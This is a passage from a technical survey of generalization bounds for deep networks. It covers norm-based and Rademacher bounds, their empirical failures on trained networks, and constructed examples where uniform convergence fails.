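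$S$ has no explicit factor for depth or width, but both can enter through the sum. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, note that $\|A^\top\|_{2,1}/\|A\|_\sigma$ is at least 1. With zero reference matrices, the sum therefore contributes a factor of at least $L^{3/2}$. Even if the product of spectral norms is 1, the bound is trivial once $L$ reaches about $n^{1/3}$, which is about 39 layers for 60,000 examples.

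The ratio can also be as large as $W$, as it is for a square matrix that rotates vectors without stretching them, since each of its $W$ rows has length 1. Ten such matrices with $W=1000$ have a product of norms of 1 but a spectral complexity of about 31,600. Dividing by the square root of 60,000 gives 129, almost the same as the 130 from the crude weight count in the previous section. The match is a coincidence, but both numbers grow in proportion to $W$. The constants and logarithms in the proof of Bartlett and colleagues, $72\ln(2W)\ln n$, multiply the 129 by about 6,000. Their bound improves on counting weights only when the matrices are far from this case, for instance when a few neurons have most of the weight or when few neurons have moved from their reference values.

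### Peeling off one layer at a time

A different technique bounds the Rademacher complexity directly and uses the Frobenius norm $\|A\|_F$, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that ReLU networks with Frobenius norms at most $F_1,\dots,F_L$ satisfy

$$\mathrm{Rad}\le 2^{L-1}\left(\prod_{j=1}^{L}F_j\right)\frac{R}{\sqrt n}.$$

Their proof removes the layers one at a time, starting from the top. Let $h(x)$ be the output of the last hidden layer. The best final matrix points along $\sum_i\sigma_i h(x_i)$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the random signs, so it contributes $F_L$ times the length of that vector. This length is largest when the layer below puts all of its norm on a single neuron, which contributes a factor of $F_{L-1}$. Removing that neuron's ReLU multiplies the bound by 2, because we are bounding an absolute value and must allow for both signs.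 The same argument applies to each layer below, until only a linear function of the input is left. For a network of depth 50, the doublings alone multiply the bound by $2^{49}$, about $6\times10^{14}$, even if every Frobenius norm is 1.

Golowich and colleagues found a way to keep the doublings from multiplying the result. They write $n\,\mathrm{Rad}$ as $\frac1\lambda\ln\exp(\lambda n\,\mathrm{Rad})$ for a free number $\lambda>0$ and use Jensen's inequality to move the exponential inside the average over signs. Peeling a layer still doubles the quantity inside the logarithm, but $L$ doublings now add only $L\ln 2/\lambda$ to the bound. The rest of the calculation adds a term proportional to λ, and the best choice of λ balances the two:

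$$\mathrm{Rad}\le\frac{R\left(\sqrt{2L\ln2}+1\right)\prod_{j=1}^{L}\|A_j\|_F}{\sqrt n}.$$

At depth 50, the factor for depth is now 9.3 instead of $6\times10^{14}$.

For some networks even the $\sqrt L$ is unnecessary. Consider a single neuron followed by a long chain of layers with one neuron each. The chain only multiplies the neuron's output by a constant, so the class is no richer than the class of single neurons. Golowich and colleagues extend this observation to general networks under two conditions: the product of the Frobenius norms is at most $F$, and the product of the spectral norms is at least $\Gamma$. The Frobenius norm of a matrix equals its spectral norm only if the matrix has rank 1, meaning that it sends every input to a multiple of one fixed vector. When $F/\Gamma$ is bounded and there are many layers, at least one of the early layers must come close to this. Replacing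 that layer by a rank-1 matrix changes the output only slightly, and then a single number carries all the information upwards. The network has become a shallow network followed by a function of one variable, and the one-variable functions with limited slope form a small class. For losses with slope at most $1/\gamma$, the complexity of the losses is at most of order

$$\frac{RF}{\gamma}\,\min\left\{\frac{(\ln n)^{3/4}\sqrt{\ln(F/\Gamma)}}{n^{1/4}},\ \sqrt{\frac Ln}\right\},$$

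where $\ln(F/\Gamma)$ counts as 1 if it is smaller. The theorem requires activation functions that, like the ReLU, act on each coordinate separately, have slope at most 1 and respect positive rescaling.

The depth-independent term shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$. With 60,000 examples and the unstated constants set to 1, it is smaller than $\sqrt{L/n}$ only for networks with more than about 9,000 layers. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that bounded products of norms are "quite restrictive in practice".

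### How large the products become

A spectral norm of 1.5 in each of 50 layers gives a product of about $6\times10^8$. The table gives the number of examples $n$ at which the product divided by $\sqrt n$ falls to 1, setting $R=\gamma=1$ and ignoring every other factor in the bounds.

| Spectral norm of each layer | Product, 10 layers | Product, 50 layers | Examples needed, 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
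| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 | 14,000 |
| 1.5 | 58 | $6.4\times10^8$ | $4\times10^{17}$ |
| 2.0 | 1,024 | $1.1\times10^{15}$ | $1.3\times10^{30}$ |

A matrix's Frobenius norm is never smaller than its spectral norm and is often much larger. A matrix that preserves lengths in $r$ directions and sends all others to zero has spectral norm 1 but Frobenius norm $\sqrt r$. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) observe in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* that when all $L$ layers have such matrices, the number of examples the peeling bound requires grows like $r^L$. For $r=100$ and ten layers, $r^L$ is $10^{20}$.

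A large product does not weaken the bound if the margins are equally large. The output of a network can be as long as $R$ times the product of the spectral norms, but only if the input to each layer lies along the direction that layer stretches most. Typical inputs do not meet this condition. A wide square matrix with the random initialisation described above has a spectral norm near 2.8, but the matrix followed by a ReLU leaves the length of a typical vector roughly unchanged. After ten such layers the product of the norms is about 33,000 while the outputs are about as long as the inputs, so the bound includes stretching that the training data never undergo.

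### What no bound of this kind can avoid

A complexity bound for the whole class cannot avoid the product of spectral norms. Bartlett and colleagues show that the ReLU networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most $r$ have Rademacher complexity at least a constant times $r\|X\|/n$. (The printed theorem omits the $1/n$ that the paper's definition implies.) A pair of ReLU neurons can pass a number through a layer unchanged, since $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. The class therefore contains all linear functions with weight vectors of length proportional to $r$, and these already have this complexity. The proof uses only linear functions, so it doesn't show how much of the rest of $S$ is necessary.

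Limiting only the spectral norms does not remove the dependence on width. Golowich and colleagues construct data and a loss for which the complexity is at least of order $R\sqrt W\prod_j s_j/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, where $s_j$ is the limit on layer $j$. The corresponding lower bound for Frobenius limits has no $\sqrt W$ factor. For networks with more than one layer, their construction needs an activation function that does not act coordinate by coordinate, so it does not cover deep ReLU networks.

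*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) studies an intermediate case, with a Frobenius norm limit on the first layer and spectral norm limits on the others, and proves a guarantee that doesn't depend on the network's size. The guarantee builds on a result for linear predictors given by a matrix of norm at most $B$. The number of examples needed to learn these predictors to accuracy ε is 2 raised to a power of order $B^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms, which the paper proves as both an upper and a lower bound. For $B=1$ and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$ examples, so a bound can be useless in practice even when it is independent of size.

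Some norms give no guarantee. Suppose we limit only the length of each neuron's incoming weight vector and leave the width free. Neyshabur and colleagues replace a neuron by $W$ identical copies and add a neuron above them that averages their outputs, with weight $1/W$ on each. The network computes the same function, but the averaging neuron's weight vector has length only $1/\sqrt W$. With three or more layers, wide enough networks can therefore fit any labels on any number of points while the product of these norms is arbitrarily small. For norms that do give a guarantee, they show that the number of examples needed grows at least like the square root of the product, up to logarithms, while their upper bound grows like its square. The true exponent may be below two, but a product that is exponential in depth still requires exponentially many examples in the worst case.

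### Adding assumptions: rank, sparsity and paths

A better bound requires assumptions about the network beyond a limit on its norms. Ledent and colleagues assume that the weight matrices have low rank. A $W\times W$ matrix of rank $r$ has only about $2Wr$ free parameters, and their bound for networks with such matrices requires on the order of $WrL^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, instead of the $W^2L^2$ obtained by counting weights. The bound depends on the product of spectral norms only through logarithms.

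Trained matrices are at best approximately low-rank, so the proof splits each matrix according to its singular values, the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. The directions with large singular values form a low-rank matrix, for which counting parameters gives a small cover. The remainder has a small Frobenius norm, so the proof uses a norm-based cover for it. A tunable number $p$ between 0 and 2 sets the balance between the two parts. The product of spectral norms appears in the final bound to the power $p/(p+2)$. For the network with 50 layers of norm 1.5, this exponent reduces the product from $6\times10^8$ to 58 at $p=\tfrac12$, and to 1 at $p=0$. A larger $p$ allows many small singular values but makes the bound depend more strongly on the product. Another version of the theorem replaces the norms of the earlier layers with the lengths of the hidden vectors on the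 training data, which avoids counting some of the stretching that never happens.

There is some reason to expect low rank. In a deep network without activation functions, weight decay on the $L$ factors is equivalent to penalising the sum of the singular values of their product, each raised to the power $2/L$. As $L$ grows, this penalty approaches a count of the nonzero singular values. Ledent and colleagues cite similar results for networks with activation functions under specific conditions. But low rank reduces the number of examples required only to a limited extent. For $W=1000$, $L=10$ and $r=50$, the number falls from 100 million to 5 million, before constants and logarithms. With 60,000 examples, even matrices of rank 1 would leave the bound above 1.

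Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks*, assume instead that each input activates few neurons. They consider one hidden layer of $W$ ReLU neurons, of which at most $k$ are active on any allowed input. Let $B$ limit the largest outgoing weight times the longest incoming vector, and let $b$ limit the largest outgoing weight times the largest added constant. Then

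$$\mathrm{Rad}\le c\,BR\,\min\left\{k,\ \sqrt{\frac{Wk}{n}}\,(\ln 2n)^{3/2}\right\}+\frac{kb}{\sqrt n}$$

for a fixed constant $c$. The saving comes from a count: over $n$ inputs there are at most $kn$ active pairs of an input and a neuron. A neuron active on $t$ inputs correlates with random signs only to the order of $\sqrt t$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality these square roots add up to at most $\sqrt{Wkn}$.

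Without the sparsity assumption, adding up the neurons separately gives a bound proportional to $W$ instead of $\sqrt{Wk}$. For 10,000 neurons with 100 active, this is an improvement by a factor of 10, but the new bound also has a logarithmic factor, which is about 40 with 60,000 examples. Ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller only if there are more than 1,600 neurons for each active one.

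The bound must still depend somewhat on width, because different inputs can activate different neurons. Li and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound using $W/k$ groups of neurons, each responding to its own input direction. The dependence on width disappears if the network has no biases and the sparsity assumption covers an entire ball around the origin. Such a network has at most $2k$ neurons with nonzero weights, because almost every input $x$ and its opposite $-x$ together activate all of them. If the network has biases about as large as the other terms, neurons can respond to small separate regions of the ball, and the dependence on width returns.

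For deeper networks, the path norm multiplies the absolute weights along each route from input to output and sums these products over all routes. In *Path Regularization*, Yu (2025) studies networks that minimise squared error plus a multiple of this norm. Yu derives a bound on test error that does not require limiting the width or the norms in advance, and shows that it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor for regression with ReLU networks. The bound also reproduces double descent, in which test error rises as a model approaches the size at which it can just fit the data, then falls again as the model grows.

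The theory assumes that the true function has a bounded norm in the matching space of infinitely wide networks, and that training finds the global minimum. Its constants may depend on the depth, so it does not settle whether the bound grows exponentially with depth. In dense networks, the penalty has to reduce the path norm a great deal, because the norm uses absolute values, which prevent positive and negative weights from cancelling. At the common initialisation, each additional layer of 1,000 neurons multiplies the path norm by about 36.

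### Distance from initialisation

Much of a wide network's norm comes from its random starting weights, which contain no information about the data. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, therefore charge a network with one hidden layer only for how far its hidden weights have moved. If $u_j^{0}$ is the initial value of $u_j$, their measure is

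$$\kappa=\sum_{j=1}^{W}|v_j|\,\|u_j-u_j^{0}\|.$$

For a single output and a loss between 0 and 1 with slope at most 1, the gap between expected and training loss is at most

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{\|v\|}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{W}\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle u_j^{0},x_i\rangle)^2}+\frac{\kappa\|X\|}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

The double sum accounts for the part of the network that uses its initial features. These features are fixed before training, so the output layer acts on them as a linear model and the usual linear bound applies. κ enters the bound only through the change in the features.

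For the network of 10,000 neurons from the beginning of this section, with 1,000 input coordinates and 60,000 examples, the term for the initial features is about 0.02. If training moves the hidden weights by a total distance of 5 and leaves the length of $v$ near its initial 1.4, then κ is at most about 7, compared with 160 for the ordinary path norm. Without constants and logarithms, κ contributes about 0.03.

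Subtracting the initial weights breaks the rescaling argument that removed the width earlier. Lei and Xie group the neurons by how far they have moved, with the distance doubling from one group to the next, and rescale within each group. Their bound depends only logarithmically on the width and holds for any activation function with bounded slope. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* had already removed the network's size from a bound based on distance from initialisation, but only for smooth activation functions.

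Most earlier bounds also measured movement by a Frobenius norm, and several carried a factor of $\sqrt W$. The difference is greatest when few neurons move. If a single neuron moves and every outgoing weight is $1/\sqrt W$, κ is smaller than the product of the Frobenius norms by a factor of $\sqrt W$. For ReLU networks with Frobenius limits, Lei and Xie prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors, provided the permitted movement is well above the norm of the smallest initial weight vector.

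Lei and Xie tested the bound on two easy problems: telling handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST (13,007 examples) and airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10 (10,000 examples). The widest MNIST network had 262,144 hidden neurons and about 269 million weights, more than 20,000 for every training example. They stopped training once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the data for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10, which helps keep the distance from initialisation small. They report bounds below 1 for highly overparameterised networks.

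These bounds are not vacuous by the usual definition, but a bound has to fall below about one half to show that the network has learned anything, because the two classes in each problem are nearly equal in size and guessing already gives that error. The result also covers only networks with one hidden layer. Since κ measures how far the hidden weights have moved, the bound is tightest for networks whose features have changed least.

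## Measurements: what the bounds say about trained networks

A bound computed for a trained network can be vacuous, rise as the training set grows even though test error falls, or rise with width or depth when larger networks predict better. Being vacuous is the least serious of these failures, because a bound that is a million times too large may still show what test error depends on if the two rise and fall together. A bound that moves in the opposite direction from test error gives a misleading explanation even if its value is small.

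### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much standard image classifiers can memorise. They replaced the label of each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with a random one of the ten classes, then trained the networks with the same settings they used for the true labels. Random labels have no relation to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising. The table gives results without weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

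| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 99.82% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.39% |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1.21 million | 99.34% | 50.51% |

After training on random labels, all four networks had a test accuracy of about 10%, the same as guessing. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. With weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), it fitted 91.18%. Zhang and colleagues report that random labels lengthened training only by "a small constant factor". A 2026 forum post, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, puts the factor at 1.5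 to 3.5.

This experiment closely resembles the definition of Rademacher complexity, and Zhang and colleagues infer that the complexity is close to 1 for these networks, which makes the bound vacuous. They used ten classes, while the definition uses two signs, but they consider the two-class version straightforward.

When trained on random labels, the Inception network has a training error of 0 and a test error of 90%, so its generalization gap is 0.9. Any valid bound that does not depend on the labels must therefore be at least 0.9 for this network, even when it trains on the true labels and the gap is only 0.14. This applies to bounds based on VC dimension, the Rademacher complexity of the whole class, and uniform stability, which limits how much replacing one training example can change the loss in the worst case.

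This test does not rule out bounds that use the trained weights or the margins. A network that has memorised random labels may have larger norms or smaller margins than one trained on true labels, so such a bound could be large for the first network and small for the second.

Restricting the class in advance does not seem to explain the good results either. With weight decay, AlexNet no longer converged on random labels, so weight decay did reduce what it could memorise. But on true labels, removing weight decay lowered its test accuracy only from 77.36% to 76.07%.

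Zhang and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about norms. Their smallest-norm kernel solution that fit the MNIST digits exactly had a norm of 220 and a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with wavelets raised the norm to 390 but lowered the error to 0.6%. The comparison is imperfect because the linear bound also depends on the length of the feature vectors, which preprocessing changes.

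### How many examples each bound would need

One way to measure how far a bound is from being useful is to calculate how many training examples would bring it down to 1. Fathollah Pour's master's thesis, *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes of Functions* (McMaster University, 2022), does this for five covering-number bounds on MNIST. The calculation keeps the trained network and its training loss fixed and adds hypothetical copies of the training set until the bound reaches 1.

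The networks were fully connected, with sigmoid activations (smooth S-shaped functions) instead of ReLUs. The standard network had three hidden layers of 250 neurons each, and the others varied the depth from two to five hidden layers or the width from 64 to 1,500 neurons. For the standard network, the two best bounds required on the order of $10^{11}$ to $10^{12}$ examples, over a million times as many as MNIST has. Across the different depths, four of the bounds were plotted on a scale from about $10^{12}$ to $10^{33}$ examples. The fifth, which multiplies the norms of the layers, required a scale that ran to $10^{147}$.

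Norm-based bounds, including the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues, did worse than bounds based on network size. In Fathollah Pour's breakdown for a network with three hidden layers of 1,500 neurons, the norms contribute a factor of about $10^9$ to the spectral bound's metric entropy, and the required precision contributes another $4\times10^4$. The product, $4\times10^{13}$, is far larger than the number of weights, about 5.7 million for these layer sizes. (The thesis prints 5 billion, which is still much smaller than the product.) In the bound that multiplies larger norms, the norms alone contribute a factor of about $10^{53}$.

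Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2022) proved the best of the five bounds in *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity*. It applies to networks with a little random noise added to the output of each layer. The noise makes two nearly equal outputs hard to tell apart, so the next layer cannot turn a tiny difference into a large one, however big its weights. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of one over the noise level, so the bound beats the other four even with noise of standard deviation $10^{-240}$, which is much too small to affect ordinary computer arithmetic. Noise at that level leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so the improvement comes from the method of proof.

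### Bounds that rise with the training set

Keeping the network fixed while $n$ grows makes norm-based bounds look better than they would in practice, because the norms of real networks change with the amount of data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) measured this change in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* by training fully connected ReLU networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST subsets of different sizes. They used stochastic gradient descent with a batch size of one, adjusting the weights after each example, and stopped once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

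As the number of training examples $n$ grew, test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, but the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a close variant of it rose at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, test error fell by about 63%, while the bounds grew by a factor of about 4.8 or more. The bounds grew as $n^{0.94}$ at width 128 and as $n^{0.79}$ at width 2,000.

The measured norms account for this growth. The product of the spectral norms rose roughly in proportion to $n$, and the distance of the weights from initialisation rose at least like $n^{0.4}$. The bound divides each layer's distance by its spectral norm. If all five layers contributed equally to the product, each spectral norm would grow like $n^{0.2}$, and the distance term would grow like $n^{0.4-0.2}=n^{0.2}$. Multiplying by the product of norms and dividing by $\sqrt n$ gives $n^{1+0.2-0.5}=n^{0.7}$, close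 to the measured rate. This is only an approximation, because the first layer grew most.

The stopping rule keeps the margin near 10, so the margin cannot offset the larger norms. The norms grow because every additional example must also reach that margin. Nagarajan and Kolter illustrate this with a linear classifier whose inputs have a few informative coordinates and many noisy ones. Each training example adds a copy of its own noise to the weight vector. These noise vectors are almost perpendicular in high dimensions, so the length of their sum grows like $\sqrt n$. Each example gets most of its margin from its own noise, which has a fixed size, so the margin stays about constant. A bound proportional to the norm divided by the product of the margin and $\sqrt n$ therefore stops shrinking as data are added. The classifier still predicts well because the stored noise has almost no effect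 on its output for a new input.

The measurements on networks are consistent with this mechanism but do not prove that it occurs in them. Nagarajan and Kolter also prove that, in similar constructed examples, every two-sided uniform convergence bound is nearly vacuous.

The growth does not depend entirely on their stopping rule. When they replaced the margin of 10 with the median training margin, the bounds still rose like $n^{0.48}$. They also trained with squared error until the training loss reached a fixed value, and the distance from initialisation grew like $n^{0.35}$.

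How the bounds grow with $n$ depends on architecture and batch size. For a single hidden layer of 50,000 neurons, the bounds fell only like $n^{-0.066}$, while test error fell like $n^{-0.35}$. With a batch size of 32 in the deep network, the bounds fell like $n^{-0.23}$, with an exponent about half that of test error. At $n = 16{,}384$, switching from large to small batches raised the bounds about a hundredfold, although test error fell slightly. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that smaller batches make the weight updates noisier and leave more of that noise in the weights.

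Bounds that count weights are far too large, but for a fixed architecture they fall like $1/\sqrt n$ up to logarithms. If the $n^{0.68}$ trend continued, no amount of data would bring the spectral bound below 1 for networks trained this way.

### Width, depth and thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than forty measures on 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The networks covered all $3^7$ combinations of three values for each of seven settings: depth, width, batch size, dropout, weight decay, learning rate (the size of each weight update) and optimizer (the update rule). Repeated runs and a second dataset of house numbers brought the total above 10,000 networks. The researchers trained every network to nearly the same training loss, since otherwise the loss itself would predict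 the generalization gap.

They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure orders the networks exactly by generalization gap and −1 if it reverses the order. They also computed the correlation within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged the results over all seven settings.

| Measure | Changing depth | Changing width | Average over seven settings |
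|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.909 | −0.171 | −0.154 |
| Spectral bound | −0.908 | −0.240 | −0.434 |
| Distance from initialisation | 0.526 | −0.166 | −0.341 |
| Path norm | 0.934 | 0.178 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, scaled to weight size | 0.824 | 0.269 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus slight noise | 0.717 | 0.360 | 0.487 |

A score of −0.909 means that the measure put about 95% of pairs in the wrong order. In this collection, deeper networks usually had smaller gaps, while the number of weights and the spectral bound rose with depth. Distance from initialisation also did badly overall, despite the theoretical case for it. It ordered networks of different depths fairly well but was wrong for all six other settings. The path norm had a positive score for every setting.

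Sharpness measures how easily small changes to the weights increase the training error. The version in the table scales each change to the size of the weight. It had the best average of the measures shown, higher even than the true gap with a little noise added. The row for the noisy gap indicates how many differences in the gap are too small to rank reliably, especially when only the width changes.

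Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) object that averages like these can hide complete failures (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*). They tested 24 measures in about 1.6 million comparisons on the same two datasets. Each test compared two collections of settings that differed in one value, with ten training runs for each, and measured how often a measure picked the network with the smaller gap. Every measure picked the wrong network in all runs of at least one test.

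How well the measures predicted the gap depended on the type of change. Most correctly predicted that more data would reduce it, although some products of Frobenius norms rose with $n$, mostly in narrow, shallow networks. This is consistent with Nagarajan and Kolter, whose bounds also fell with $n$ once they used larger batches.

The effects of changing depth were much harder to predict. Most measures failed in most tests, and on CIFAR-10 none did much better on average than chance. Jiang and colleagues had found several measures that predicted these effects well, but most of their networks used dropout, and those of Dziugaite and colleagues did not. The path norm's score of 0.934 may therefore apply to only one family of networks.

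For width, only 328 of 4,000 available tests remained after filtering out differences too small to distinguish from random variation. The networks were so overparameterised that extra width barely changed the gap. A measure that rises steeply with width is still wrong here, but a rank correlation computed from nearly equal gaps is weak evidence about any measure. In 2026, Li and Xu varied width and depth for a newer covering argument, evaluated at the trained network.

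### Re-tests in 2025 and 2026

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested whether measures stay stable when a small change in training barely affects test error. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on between 100 and 50,000 FashionMNIST clothing images. With one common optimizer, the path norm began near $10^5$ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With another optimizer, Adam, it was near 0.1 and no longer moved in a single direction. Reducing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm to between $10^5$ and $10^6$, and it again fell as data were added, by four orders of magnitude. These changes weaken the case for the path norm, which had done well in the earlier averages.

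They also examined a PAC-Bayes measure, which increases with the trained model's divergence from a prior chosen before seeing the data. This measure was less sensitive to the optimizer but had nearly the same value for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors differ widely. Some other PAC-Bayes bounds give useful numerical limits on test error.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, get a more favourable result by keeping the two measures separate. Jiang and colleagues had combined sharpness and weight norm into single formulas, which scored 0.360 and 0.398. Cheng and colleagues instead compare only pairs of networks in which one has both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and count how often that network has the larger generalization gap. They tried sixteen combinations of measures and found that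 some worked well across many architectures, optimizers and datasets. Sharpness usually worked much better when measured with larger changes to the weights than with infinitesimal ones.

Their method makes no prediction when one network is sharper and the other is more complex, so it is a weaker test of the measures than a full ranking. They also report that even combinations of measures that work well elsewhere explain some training regimes poorly.

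*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another measure and reports that its rank correlation with the gap is stronger than that of competing measures on CIFAR-10 and other tasks. The measure has an adjustable parameter, and the reported correlation uses the value that gave the best result, which is an advantage over measures with nothing to adjust. A fairer test would choose the parameter on one set of networks and measure the correlation on another.

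### Correlation and cause

A training setting can change both a measure and the generalization gap without the measure affecting the gap. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary measure that ranks networks correctly by depth and orders them randomly when depths are equal. Across their networks, its overall correlation would be 0.362, close to the path norm's 0.373. Varying one setting at a time and averaging the resulting correlations reduces the imaginary measure's score to 0.11 but the path norm's only to 0.311, so the path norm reflects more than depth. It could still reflect some other consequence of training that affects the gap.

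Jiang and colleagues also checked whether a measure still gave information about the gap once they knew one or two of the training settings. The spectral bound gave the most information of the norm-based measures, but its correlation with the gap was negative, and most of the information came from depth. They could not hold all seven settings fixed, because that would have left no systematic variation to study.

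A direct test of whether a measure causes test error would change the measure and nothing else. In a linear classifier, doubling the weight vector does this, because it doubles the norm without changing any prediction. Dziugaite and colleagues use this example to show that a bound based on the learned norm can predict test error well across ordinary training runs even though the norm does not cause the error. Training produces both the norm and the classifier from the same data, so the norm can correlate with the classifier's test error as long as no one changes the norm separately.

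Zhang and Louis made the same kind of change in deep networks with normalisation layers, which rescale intermediate outputs so that the overall size of the preceding weights does not matter. They proved that two different schedules of learning rate and weight decay give identical predictions at every step of training, even though one makes the weights grow enormously. The raw size of the weights therefore cannot determine test error in these networks.

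Adding a measure to the training objective does not settle the question either. If penalising it fails to improve test error, the penalty may have made training harder, or ordinary gradient descent may already have been keeping the measure small. If test error does improve, the cause may be some other change the penalty made to the network. Weight decay often improves test accuracy, yet the weight norm it penalises can change when neurons are rescaled, even if the network still computes the same function. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measure complexity from the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, which change only if the function does. This measure gave more consistent results than the three based on weights.

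## Constructed examples in which uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter constructed several artificial problems in which a trained classifier has almost no test error, yet every two-sided uniform convergence bound is close to 1, even for a class that contains only the classifiers training produces. In these problems, choosing different norms from those in the previous section would not fix the bounds. The proof uses the fact that a two-sided bound limits the absolute difference between training and test error, and therefore also limits how much worse a classifier can do on a sample than on new data.

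### One gradient step with many noise coordinates

The simplest case is the linear classifier from the previous section, which stores the noise of its training examples in its weights. Each input has $K$ signal coordinates and $D$ noise coordinates, with $D$ much larger than $n$. The signal part is $2yu$, where $y$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The noise part $z$ is Gaussian with variance $32/D$ in each coordinate, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 to increase $y f(x)$ on every training example. This step adds $y_i$ times each input to the weights, giving

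$$w_{\text{signal}} = 2nu, \qquad w_{\text{noise}} = \sum_{i=1}^n y_i z_i.$$

The margin on training example $i$ is then

$$y_i f(x_i) = 4 + \|z_i\|^2 + y_i\sum_{j\ne i} y_j\langle z_j, z_i\rangle.$$

The 4 comes from the signal, $\|z_i\|^2$ from the example's own noise, and the last term from the noise of the other examples. The last term has mean zero and a standard deviation of about $32\sqrt{n/D}$, which is about 1 for 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates.

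A new example has fresh noise, so the large middle term is absent. If we take a training example and replace $z_i$ with $-z_i$, keeping its signal and label, the middle term changes sign.

| Input | Signal | Own noise | Other examples' noise | Typical margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | ±1 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0 | ±1 | 4 |
| Training example with flipped noise | 4 | −32 | ±1 | −28 |

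With these numbers the classifier gets about one new example in 25,000 wrong, but it gets all 1,000 flipped examples wrong.

The flipped set $S'$ has the same distribution as any other sample, because reversing the sign of Gaussian noise doesn't change its distribution. A uniform bound may fail on a fraction δ of all samples, but the excluded samples must be the same for every classifier, so we can't exclude $S'$ only for the classifier trained on $S$.

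For a random $S$, the argument could fail in four ways: $S$ is an exception, $S'$ is an exception, the trained classifier has test error above a small number ε, or it classifies some point of $S'$ correctly. Each has probability at most δ, so if δ is below 1/4, some $S$ avoids all four. For that $S$, the classifier's error on $S'$ is 1 and its test error is at most ε. The bound must cover the difference, so it is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

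Shrinking the class does not help, because the proof uses only a classifier that training produces from an allowed sample and that has a tiny test error.

The test error in this example unrealistically rises with $n$, because with $D$ fixed, more data means more stored noise. Nagarajan and Kolter show that this is easy to fix by making the learner also estimate the signal direction from imperfect examples. This adds an error of order $\sqrt{K/n}$, which falls with $n$ and dominates when $D$ is large enough.

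### Two concentric spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter's second construction has no separate noise coordinates. Inputs have 1,000 coordinates and lie on a sphere of radius 1 or 1.1, and the label indicates which sphere. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons on samples of 4,096 to 65,536 points, with the same stopping rule as in their MNIST experiments. Test error fell roughly as $n^{-1/2}$.

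They then moved every training point straight in or out to the other sphere and swapped its label. The resulting set has the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it. Plots show that the decision boundary bulges around each training point far enough to put both spheres on the same side, so the network gives the moved point its original label. Around a random point, the boundary usually runs between the spheres.

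This is a stronger property than having adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that a network misclassifies them. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* points out that earlier work on the same spheres had found misclassified points by perturbing test points in arbitrary directions. For uniform convergence to fail, the misclassified points have to correspond to the training points and form a sample that could equally well have come from the original distribution.

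The effect depends on the details. With an outer radius of 2, the network learned to classify both the test set and the moved points perfectly. Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced it to the constant that the network adds to its output. For an infinitely wide ReLU network with no other added constants, trained with squared error, multiplying an input by $\alpha>0$ gives

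$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)b,$$

where $b$ depends on the training set and on how large the output constant is at initialisation. If $b$ is zero, moving a point between the spheres never changes the sign of its score. The network fits the training labels exactly, so for radii 1 and 1.1 it gets every moved point wrong when $b$ is below 10 and every one right when $b$ is above 11.

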